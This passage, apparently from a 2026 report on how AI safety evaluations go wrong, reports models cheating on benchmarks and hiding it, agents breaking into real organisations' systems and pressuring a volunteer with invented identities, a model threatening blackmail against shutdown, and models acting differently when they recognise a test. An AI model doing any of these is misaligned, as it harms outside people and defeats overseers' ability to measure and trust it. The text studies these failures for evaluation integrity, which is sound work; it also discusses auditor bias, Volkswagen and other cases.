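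On Cybench, another cybersecurity test, solution contamination accounted for only 0.3% of runs. But NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, attributes all four cases to OpenAI models, three to GPT-5 and one to o3, so even rare cheating can bias a comparison between developers. Cheating can also have a larger effect on scores. NIST cites the evaluator Scale AI, which caught models looking up answers online and found that their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked the site that hosted many of the tests.

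Neither institute infers that the models meant to deceive anyone. CAISI considers the measurement invalid because the model departed from what the evaluator intended to test, regardless of the model's intentions. Asking the model is not a reliable check either. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

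Transluce's experiment suggested that models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. This can happen without the developer planning it or the evaluator noticing, so a result can be misleading without any person intending it.

People can still be at fault for how they respond when a model cheats. An evaluator who had never heard of models cheating might reasonably have trusted a high score. Now that several institutes have documented the problem, an evaluator who publishes such a score without checking any transcripts is probably negligent. An evaluator who sees signs of cheating and publishes without investigating further is reckless.

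### Faulty set-up

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three, spread over six runs, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. All three involved test environments from Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

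In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the remaining run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

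The open connection also undermined the tests as a measure of Claude's skill. If Claude couldn't reach the machine it was meant to attack, a failing score would mostly reflect the network problem.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The contractor replied that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that there were no current open issues. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular said that Meta's incident arose from the same problem as Anthropic's. When developers share a contractor, one mistake can spoil tests for several of them, and their results may then agree because the tests had the same fault.

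Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, and monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped expose the problem sooner. Failing to take these precautions looks like negligence if competent evaluators were already taking them, but it isn't clear that they were. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch its cyber tests live.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models' alignment, meaning how well they act as people intend. Anthropic sells the models, so it has an obvious reason to prefer that description. Good evidence also supports the description, since Claude had false information about where it was. But the older Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and did not stop.

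An incident at AISI makes it harder still to blame the set-up alone. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber test in July. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. AISI had deliberately provided internet access, to see what the models could do at their best. In some runs, it had also mistakenly used a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

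AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models grew more capable. It misjudged a known risk, whereas Anthropic and Irregular did not know their connection was open.

### The marks of honest error

People who investigate a wrong result usually ask whether the errors all favoured one side, whether those responsible disclosed them promptly, and whether others can check the fix. An honest evaluator should do well on these points but may not, and a careful manipulator can also do well on them.

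The errors in SWE-bench Verified raised some scores and lowered others, and METR's penalty had the same mixed effect on time horizons. This mix would be expected if nobody was steering the results. But honest errors can also all go in one direction, since weak elicitation and tests that reject correct answers always lower capability scores. Counting the errors in each direction is therefore useful only if one knows which direction honest errors would have taken. A mixed record doesn't prove honesty either, because a developer that rigs one important test can leave ordinary mistakes in all the others.

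In several of these cases, the party disclosed the problem fairly quickly once it knew, though not always soon after the problem arose. Epoch AI warned readers about FrontierMath a month before it had a corrected version. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, began notifying the affected organisations on the 27th and published on the 30th. However, the earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

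Early disclosure can also lead to errors. Anthropic (2026) wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed some of the relevant ones. In August, while gathering material for a review by METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the scale of the search behind the fuller account. If Anthropic had waited to finish such a search, its first account would have been more accurate, but the company would have looked more secretive in July. Early disclosure can also be tactical, since it lets a company that expects to be exposed describe the problem first.

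METR's correction is the easiest to check. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data and keeps a dated log of changes, so an outside statistician can fit the curves with and without the penalty. Most of its tasks are private, however, so outsiders can't judge whether they are sound. Epoch AI has kept the old version of FrontierMath available but has made only 12 problems public. Publishing the rest would let developers train on them, but keeping them private prevents outsiders from checking most of the repairs.

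A correction that anyone can reproduce shows that the new figure is right, but not that the original error was honest. A tester who had added METR's penalty on purpose and feared being caught could have published the same code and apology.

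## How pressure bends results without intent to deceive

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for the model, the time to test it and an invitation to come back. This can shift their judgment toward the developer's view even when they believe everything they report. Financial auditors face the same problem, because the companies they audit also hire and pay them. Much of the evidence on how this shift happens comes from accounting, because psychologists have studied auditors closely.

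### How a sincere evaluator comes to lean

Suppose a model writes a laboratory protocol that is correct except for one wrong temperature. A grader could mark it as a failure, because the protocol wouldn't work as written, or as a success, because a trained user would spot the mistake. A grader who hopes for a low score will find the first argument persuasive and move on, while one who expects the model to be dangerous will prefer the second. If 10 of 40 answers are this ambiguous, the grader's hopes or expectations can move the score by up to 25 percentage points, even though every mark is defensible.

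Concessions can also build up slowly. An evaluator might accept a week for a narrow test, then a week for a full one at the next release, and then drop the caveat about time because everyone is used to a week. Each step looks small next to the one before. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Earlier reports add to the pressure to stay lenient, because an evaluator who becomes stricter may have to explain why those reports were not.

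Evaluators are more likely to be aware that they fear losing access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over the people who test their models. An evaluator that writes a harsh report might lose its next invitation within months, while a lenient report might harm strangers years later, perhaps without anyone tracing the harm back to it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, make a similar point about auditors, who know their clients personally but not the investors who rely on their work.

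### Three experiments on conflict of interest

The 2010 paper reports three experiments. The first involved 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half were told that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.037).

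The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company when it was their client, but less clearly. The paper reports a p-value of 0.081 next to a test statistic that implies about 0.046, so one of the two is probably a misprint. Some auditors had to work out the right figure before judging the company's version, but this made no detectable difference. Evaluators may therefore not stay neutral even if they reach their own score before judging the developer's.

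An eight-point gap is modest, but these auditors had reasons to guard against bias. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice that the Supreme Court later overturned. They had also signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, the exercise did not reward accuracy, so some of them may have knowingly given the answer a client would want.

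To address that doubt, Moore and colleagues had 112 people in the second experiment act out the sale of a company in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their own side, the agents each gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a $3 bonus if it fell within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Agents who had only been exaggerating for their clients should have stopped at this point. The third experiment used the same procedure with another 112 people.

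| Average private estimates, in millions of dollars | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents | 17.6 | 16.5 |
| Buyers' agents | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Gap between the two | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Part of the gap that agents put down to their role | 1.0 | 1.8 |

All the agents had read the same material about the company, so the gap is a fair measure of how much their role affected their judgment. They knew about this effect, but they accounted for only about an eighth of the gap in the second experiment and a third in the third. They also overestimated their accuracy in the third experiment, where 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure and only 25% were.

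Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay in the second experiment and how well the agents knew their clients in the third. Neither significantly changed the private estimates, but each experiment had only 56 agents spread over six groups, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Even agents paid a flat fee leaned toward their clients, so an evaluator can't assume it is neutral just because it takes no money from a developer.

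The laboratory results may have other explanations. Agents may have wanted their private figures to match what they had already said in public, and unlike real auditors, none of them risked punishment for fraud. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both points but reply that professionals probably feel even more need to appear consistent, and that the threat of punishment is too remote to offset a client's everyday influence.

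### Whether unconscious bias is an excuse

In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the United States introduced harsher criminal penalties for fraud. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore responded with *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a *Harvard Business Review* article arguing that the main cause of bad audits was unconscious bias, not corruption. Accounting leaves so much to judgment, and auditors work so closely with their clients, that even honest and meticulous auditors can end up hiding a company's true condition. Harsher penalties do little to deter people who don't realise they are doing anything wrong. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission to eliminate the conflicts of interest instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions.

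The experiments support part of this thesis, since people who were trying to be accurate still favoured their side. But the experiments used hypothetical accounts, so they can't show that bias spoils more audits than corruption does in real firms.

Critics can also object that the idea of unconscious bias excuses people who knew what they were doing. Berry, in *Unconscious Bias Not Corruption Causes Bad Audits*, presents Moore as arguing both that auditors don't realise they favour their clients and that few accountants are willing to go against the clients who pay them. An auditor who keeps quiet for fear of dismissal is making a conscious calculation. The agents in the laboratory were also aware of their bias. In the second experiment, they rated it at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10.

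This objection limits what unconscious bias can excuse, but it doesn't refute the thesis. Bias may explain why an evaluator marked an ambiguous answer generously. It doesn't excuse an evaluator who feels the pressure and takes no precautions, such as asking someone with no stake in the result to grade a sample. It also doesn't excuse one who knows or strongly suspects that the score is wrong.

### Pressure to please developers

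Pressure can arise without anyone asking for a softer result. SecureBio, for example, had four days with GPT-6 Astra, while the voluntary AEF-1 standard says 20 or more are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside teams often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An evaluator offered too little time can refuse, which leaves the model with one fewer outside test, or accept and risk putting its name on a weak test.

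SecureBio responds to this risk by committing, in its published principles, to tell readers when its access was inadequate. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but it never accepts funding that depends on the results. Its disclosure about Astra is consistent with these rules. The missing days are evidence that SecureBio was under pressure, but they don't show that the pressure made its conclusion more favourable.

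METR was unusually open in its *Frontier Risk Report* about how its need for good relations with AI companies had affected its judgment calls. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions.

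Leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice, but if METR cut weak criticisms and kept equally weak praise, the report would favor the companies even though each cut was reasonable. METR made these choices deliberately, so accommodation can be conscious. It didn't conceal that it had made them, but readers can't correct for claims they have never seen.

METR's other ties to AI companies are financial and personal. METR says it has never accepted funding from the companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. NPR quotes METR as acknowledging that such benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. It has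 adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against potential bias.

One of these relationships drew public criticism. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended, but the tie could still matter in future work on OpenAI. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit. Experts without such ties may therefore be hard to find.

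METR and SecureBio both rely on disclosure, which may help less than people expect. Decision Science News describes research by Daylian Cain, Moore and Loewenstein in which disclosing a conflict of interest could make advice more biased. One explanation they offer is that advisers feel morally licensed to give biased advice once they have warned their listeners. This research doesn't show that METR or SecureBio did so, but even a frank disclosure doesn't prove that a result is neutral.

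Accenture has a commercial conflict of interest. It is to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and NPR reports that it already works with another part of the company to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. If its evaluators reported a serious danger, they could damage a product their colleagues help sell. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. According to the paper, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

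Within days of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture would probably not meet that condition. But the forum has its own interest in the matter, because it is an industry group of evaluators, some of which might compete with Accenture for this work. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment. Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which don't mention the potential conflict.

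Epoch AI published its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding in December, around the time that OpenAI announced a record score by its o3 model on the test. In January 2025, critics complained that some of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that this was a mistake. He said that Epoch had agreed to a contract that barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

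None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. But the late disclosure deprived contributors of a fact they might have wanted before agreeing to help, and early readers couldn't take the funder's interest into account. Epoch accepted silence as a condition of the deal, which looks more like giving way to a funder than planning to mislead people about a score. Still, Epoch knew it was withholding the information, so unconscious bias can't explain the silence.

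An evaluator might defend such concessions by arguing that cooperation gives it influence, because a company is more likely to fix a problem found by a trusted partner. There is little public evidence of such influence. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It classified 211 as adverse findings that might point to a credible safety hazard, and 179 of these met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

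The 86% of serious findings with no documented response may include problems that companies fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator. Because Brundage and colleagues found public reporting to be patchy, the true response rate is probably higher. Even so, an evaluator that softens a report to keep its influence would struggle to prove that doing so was worthwhile.

### Pressure toward alarm

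The same psychology can also lead evaluators to overestimate danger. In laboratory experiments, buyers' agents gave low valuations and sellers' agents gave high ones. An evaluator whose donors fear an AI catastrophe, or whose reputation rests on frightening discoveries, may read an ambiguous transcript as evidence of a plot.

According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI researchers wrote in July 2025 that many studies of scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and drew exaggerated conclusions. They compared the field to research in the 1970s, when scientists excited by the prospect of talking to apes read too much into chimpanzees' use of sign language. Strong hopes could lead those scientists to misread ambiguous gestures without any intent to deceive.

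Others took the criticism further. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that the methods were "effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind said that most scheming papers interpret cherry-picked results. Both had interests of their own, since Sacks served an administration wary of regulating AI and Krier works for a developer. In the remarks Transformer quotes, neither shows that a researcher changed a result for money or attention. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher, said that people in AI safety often talk about using "scary demos" to persuade policymakers and bring in more money. He considered this a valid tactic, as long as people kept it separate from scientific measurement.

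Much of the argument concerned a 2025 experiment by Anthropic. Researchers gave each model access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the team had set out to create a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". When a model found a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers changed the scenario to remove that option.

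Lynch defended this as a way to educate people about the risk, and pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said that the team had stressed that the set-up was artificial whenever it discussed the result, and that researchers weren't necessarily to blame for other people's misreadings. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, objected to applying AISI's criticisms to work like his. AISI had praised the control condition in one of his studies and had said that not all of its criticisms applied to every paper.

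Lynch's method is sound if the aim is to find out whether a model can behave this way. It doesn't estimate how often models do so in ordinary use, and many news reports failed to make that clear. A researcher who explains the set-up hasn't deceived anyone, but one who designs a demonstration to shock and welcomes the resulting headlines has less reason to correct them.

Curi reports that some critics object to METR's links with AI companies and others to its ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The first group would expect METR to understate danger and the second to exaggerate it. METR's correction in March 2026 lowered its estimates for recent models, which is not what one would expect if it simply wanted to cause alarm. Both criticisms could still be right, because a group could go easy on a particular company while overstating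 the danger of AI in general.

### The dispute over DeepSeek

Governments can have a stake in the result too. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It concluded that the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, were much easier to jailbreak, and repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives more often. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the results as proof of American superiority and warned against relying on foreign AI. CAISI is part of his department, and the administration's AI Action Plan had called for it to examine Chinese models for party propaganda.

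Critics accused CAISI of serving a national interest. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called the evaluation a political attack and argued that CAISI had found no hidden spyware or backdoors in DeepSeek's models. His objection is a better response to a charge of espionage than to the findings on jailbreaks, because a model without spyware can still help anyone who asks it for malicious code.

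National interest could have influenced the evaluation of DeepSeek's models even if every score is correct. Officials chose which country's models to examine and decided that Chinese propaganda was worth measuring. They also compared DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, with several American models available only through their developers' services, where the developers can add further protections. The comparison was useful to an American business choosing between products, but less useful for judging which country trains safer models.

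In CAISI's favour, it published its methods, and its staff have also reported cheating by models from OpenAI, an American company. Researchers outside both countries could check the jailbreak results by running the same attacks on DeepSeek's models and on an American model that anyone can download. If they found the same gap between the models, CAISI's finding would be much harder to dismiss as politics, regardless of what Lutnick had hoped the evaluation would show.

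## Cases of proven and alleged manipulation

Repeating a test can show that a result is wrong, but to show that someone rigged it, investigators need evidence of what people knew at the time. Volkswagen's emissions scandal produced an unusual amount of this evidence because the company pleaded guilty and accepted a detailed account of what its staff had done.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

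A car maker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new model in the United States. The California Air Resources Board issues separate certificates for California. The company submits results from standard laboratory tests, in which the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. It must also describe and justify any device that changes how the emission controls work. Regulators therefore depend heavily on what the company tells them, much as readers of a system card depend on the AI developer.

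According to the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen, the scheme began in 2006 because supervisors realised that they couldn't design a diesel car for the American market that would both meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. Engineers instead wrote software that recognised the published test sequence and kept the car within the limits during tests. On the road, the software cut back the emission controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

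Some staff objected early on. In May 2006, an engineer warned colleagues by email that the function existed only to beat the test and could "absolutely not be used" in its current form for the American project. That November, employees explained the software to the supervisor in charge of engine development, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

The cars had been on sale for about five years when outsiders noticed a problem. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, measured the emissions of three vehicles on the road. Two were Volkswagen diesels, and they emitted up to about 40 times the limit for laboratory tests. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014.

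A gap that large was suspicious but could have had an innocent cause. Drivers accelerate harder than the test sequence requires, and a faulty part might work in a laboratory and fail on a hill. Volkswagen engineers formed a task force to deal with the regulators' questions, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In late April, the task force briefed one supervisor on the fines the company might face if regulators found out. On 1 October 2014, employees told the California regulators that driving patterns and technical issues accounted for the gap. The company also proposed software and hardware "fixes" without revealing why the cars polluted so much.

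According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, this exchange between Volkswagen and regulators lasted more than 18 months. The regulators asked increasingly specific questions and tested the cars themselves. They also threatened not to certify the 2016 models, so Volkswagen could no longer give vague answers without consequences.

On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for keeping the software secret at a meeting with California regulators. At the meeting the next day, an employee disobeyed instructions and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. On 3 September, a supervisor formally admitted that the company had installed a defeat device, the legal term for a system that undermines emission controls in this way, but he falsely implied that he hadn't known about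 it before. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* made the matter public on 18 September.

That admission covered only the cars with 2-litre engines. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had designed a 3-litre engine with its own defeat device. In January 2015, the California regulators refused to approve the 2016 cars with this engine until Audi confirmed that they didn't have the same problem as the 2-litre cars. Audi's staff gave that assurance on 24 March, and the regulators approved the cars the next day. On 2 November, two months after the first admission, Volkswagen publicly denied that the 3-litre engines contained forbidden software. Audi conceded on 19 November that they did. A company that has admitted one manipulation may still be hiding another, so an admission is a reason to examine its other results more closely.

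The strongest evidence of intent concerns events before the road tests. In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the exhaust system. They explained this to two supervisors using a document that described the software, and both supervisors told them to destroy it. The engineers then made the software better at recognising a test by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen added this feature to cars already on the road through a software update, which it presented to customers as an improvement.

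An accidental fault can make a car run more cleanly in a laboratory than on the road. The steering-wheel feature is much harder to explain as an honest mistake than the road results were, because engineers who find such a fault don't try to make it better at recognising the laboratory.

About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees also tried to destroy evidence by deleting thousands of documents. In late August 2015, a company lawyer had told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should check what they had, which several took as advice to delete it. The company later recovered many of the documents and reported the deletions to prosecutors itself. Without the recovered documents, investigators might have found it much harder to establish who had known what.

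In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* confirms that Judge Sean Cox accepted the plea. The scheme involved about 585,000 vehicles, and the criminal fine was $2.8 billion. The company's guilt is settled, but the statement of facts doesn't establish how high in the company people knew about the scheme, because the supervisors it describes all ranked below the main management board. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees, but neither the indictments nor the company's plea established that any of them was guilty.

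An AI developer could do something similar by training a model to recognise safety tests and refuse dangerous requests only during them. A difference in behaviour between tests and ordinary use would be weaker evidence against that developer than it was against Volkswagen, because a model may learn to do this in training without anyone intending it, whereas a car recognises a test only if someone programs it to. Investigators would need to know what the developer's staff had asked for and what they did after noticing the difference.

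### The copied papers of BF Borgers

Volkswagen deceived the people who checked its cars, but sometimes the checkers cheat. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2024), charged the accounting firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with deliberate and systemic failures to follow auditing standards. Between January 2021 and June 2023, the firm's audits and reviews went into more than 1,500 filings by 369 clients, and at least 75% of those filings relied on work that fell short of the standards.

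Incompetence could produce a failure rate like that. A firm with too many clients and too few staff might skip planning meetings, forget to have a second person review the work, and keep poor notes. Its working papers, which record what the auditors did and found, would then have gaps.

The audit firm BF Borgers kept papers recording work that nobody had done. The SEC found that staff, at Benjamin Borgers's direction, had copied papers from earlier audits, changed only the relevant dates and passed them off as current. The papers regularly described planning meetings that never happened, and falsely showed that Borgers and a second reviewer had examined and approved the work.

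At BF Borgers, staff made old audit papers look new by changing the date and nothing else. An auditor might sensibly start from last year's file if the client's business has hardly changed, and might leave old material in by mistake when working quickly. But an auditor who forgot to update a file would probably have left the old date on it too. The reused records of meetings are even harder to explain as an oversight, because they are no evidence that anyone met this year, whereas last year's description of a client's business may still be accurate.

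The approvals also suggest deliberate manipulation. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers*, Borgers gave one staff member usernames to sign off as the staff auditor, the partner in charge and the quality reviewer. That person entered all the approvals within seconds of each other. The firm had not engaged a quality reviewer for audits and reviews used in at least 1,625 filings and disclosures. A partner might claim that he had read the papers and left an assistant to record his approval. This could explain his own sign-off, but not a quality reviewer's approval where the firm had not engaged one.

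BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and the SEC permanently suspended both from practising before it as accountants. They settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case therefore rests on a regulator's conclusions rather than a confession or trial verdict, so it is less firmly settled than Volkswagen's. Still, the findings describe specific documents and sign-offs, and it is hard to think of an honest explanation for the whole pattern.

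These findings don't show that the clients' accounts were wrong. A company could have kept accurate books without knowing that its auditor wasn't checking them. Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024), a law firm's note on the case, still predicts that lawyers will look for ways to sue the clients, possibly without having to prove that the clients knew of or intended any deception. Similarly, discovering that someone had fabricated a safety evaluation would leave the model's safety unknown, but wouldn't show that the model was dangerous.

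Volkswagen's engineers needed a particular result, but Borgers may not have cared what his clients' accounts looked like, since copying old papers saves work whether the accounts are good or bad. An AI evaluator could cheat as Borgers did by charging for red-teaming of a new model and handing over last year's transcripts with the model's name changed. Anyone who looked only for results that favoured the developer could miss this, because the fabricated report might reach the right conclusion by chance.

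### The lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, has made an accusation about AI safety testing. He joined in April 2024, built software for training and evaluating xAI's models, and moved full-time to the safety team in July 2025. The company fired him that September. The *Complaint* (2026) that his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed in a California court on 9 June alleges that xAI fired him in retaliation for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, is also a defendant.

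The accusation of manipulation takes up a single paragraph. Kim claims that around August 2025, when xAI was releasing a model called Grok Code 1, his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, tried to thwart European Union safety rules by "misrepresenting aspects of the model in order to avoid legally required testing". Kim also claims that Ba indicated he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and that Musk ultimately had to intervene.

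The Financial Express gave a slightly different version, in which Ba had allegedly misrepresented metrics to avoid an audit. The two versions describe different kinds of misconduct. Falsifying a metric is plainly manipulation, because the reported measurement is false. Misdescribing a model so that it escapes testing may deceive a regulator, but it produces no false test result, so it would be evading an evaluation rather than rigging one. The public could still end up just as poorly informed about the model.

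Kim doesn't specify which aspects of the model Ba misrepresented, whom he misled, which European rule required the tests, or how Kim learned of it. Without these details, an innocent explanation is hard to rule out. A company could honestly believe that a rule didn't cover a model built for writing code, or an executive in a hurry could describe a model carelessly. If Ba did say he preferred an unsafe model to a weak one, he had a motive to avoid testing, but that wouldn't prove he lied to avoid it.

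Musk's intervention may be the easiest part of the story to check, because he and others at the company could confirm or deny it. If he did intervene, Ba's attempt may have failed and xAI may have carried out the tests. Kim presents Musk throughout as wanting xAI to obey the law and Ba as ignoring Musk's directives.

Kim also claims that xAI neglected testing. In July 2025, he proposed stronger evaluations of whether Grok could help someone make a biological weapon. Kim says that when he raised the possibility that Grok could help with anthrax, Ba indicated that this wasn't a concern. If this is accurate, Ba at least dismissed a serious risk and was perhaps reckless. But failing to run a test misleads people only if the company implies that it has run one or that the model is safe. Kim does allege that xAI misrepresented Grok to consumers as safe and unbiased, although he presents this as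 what he believed when he complained.

When the Financial Express published its report, neither xAI nor SpaceX had formally commented. Ba had left xAI in February 2026 to return to the University of Toronto. He isn't a defendant, so he doesn't have to file an answer to the accusation. Kim says Ba told him at the dismissal that his safety project was "not working out", which, if true, would be an ordinary reason to let someone go.

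Kim disputes that reason. He says that Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, joined the meeting by phone and objected. According to Kim, Hendrycks told him later that night that Ba had repeatedly changed his explanation. Hendrycks had been working on the project with Kim, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he could testify about what he heard. The timing also gives some support to Kim's claim of retaliation. Kim briefed Musk on the project on Friday, 12 September, and Ba fired Kim the following Monday, the week he planned to present his findings to the company's leaders. None of this shows much about what Ba did about Grok Code 1.

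Kim also has a financial interest in the case, since he is seeking damages and claims that xAI fired him partly to prevent his shares from vesting. That interest is a reason to wait for documents or testimony from other people, though it is normal for someone who has lost a job and doesn't make him unreliable.

The court may never decide whether Ba misrepresented the model. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) treats the case as one of wrongful dismissal, and Kim's five legal claims all concern how xAI treated him. His main retaliation claim argues that he had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting violations of the law. He cites Grok's racial discrimination and its potential to help people make illegal weapons, but not the episode involving the EU. A jury could therefore award him damages without considering what Ba said about Grok Code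 1. A finding that xAI fired Kim for a good reason wouldn't clear Ba, and a settlement would probably leave the question open.

### What the number of proven cases can show

A lack of proven cases in AI doesn't show that developers and evaluators rarely rig safety tests, because a manipulation can stay secret for a long time even when many people know about it and some of them are unhappy with it. At the start of 2014, Volkswagen's manipulation was also unproven, although its staff had been using software for years to lower emissions during tests. Several engineers had taken their objections to supervisors, but regulators didn't learn what the software did until August 2015.

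The discovery of Volkswagen's cheating also depended on the researchers being able to fit portable measuring equipment to an ordinary car and drive it without the company's permission. Outsiders can test a released AI model too, but they usually can't test the internal versions that a developer reports on. An outsider who gets a different score also may not know whether someone rigged the original evaluation or simply used different tools.

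Regulators could demand answers from Volkswagen and keep its new cars off the market, and they still took well over a year to get the truth. An AI evaluator that works by invitation has much less power. In the BF Borgers case, the SEC was helped by auditing rules that require firms to keep working papers, because the firm had to forge some. An AI evaluator with no duty to keep records could skip a test and leave investigators much less evidence.

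An absence of proven cases is reassuring only if investigators would probably have detected manipulation and been able to prove it. In an invented example, developers and evaluators rig 20 tests. Each test has a one-in-ten chance of arousing serious suspicion, and one in ten of the suspected cases ends in a formal finding. Each rigged test then has a 1% chance of becoming a proven case, and the chance that none of the 20 does is about 82% (0.99²⁰). If the odds at both stages were one in two, the chance of no proven cases would fall to about 0.3% (0.75²⁰).

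Poor detection doesn't show that manipulation is common. We would also expect an absence of findings if nobody were cheating, and many wrong results have well-documented causes such as faulty graders and misconfigured networks. Someone who suspects a developer of rigging a test still needs evidence about that test.

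## Tests that reveal manipulated results

Investigators can check a suspicious result most directly by running the test again. They can also test without warning, compare the tested model with the one sold to customers, or design an audit that is hard to game. All of these methods can raise false alarms, so investigators need to know which innocent causes could produce the same signal.

### Repeated runs

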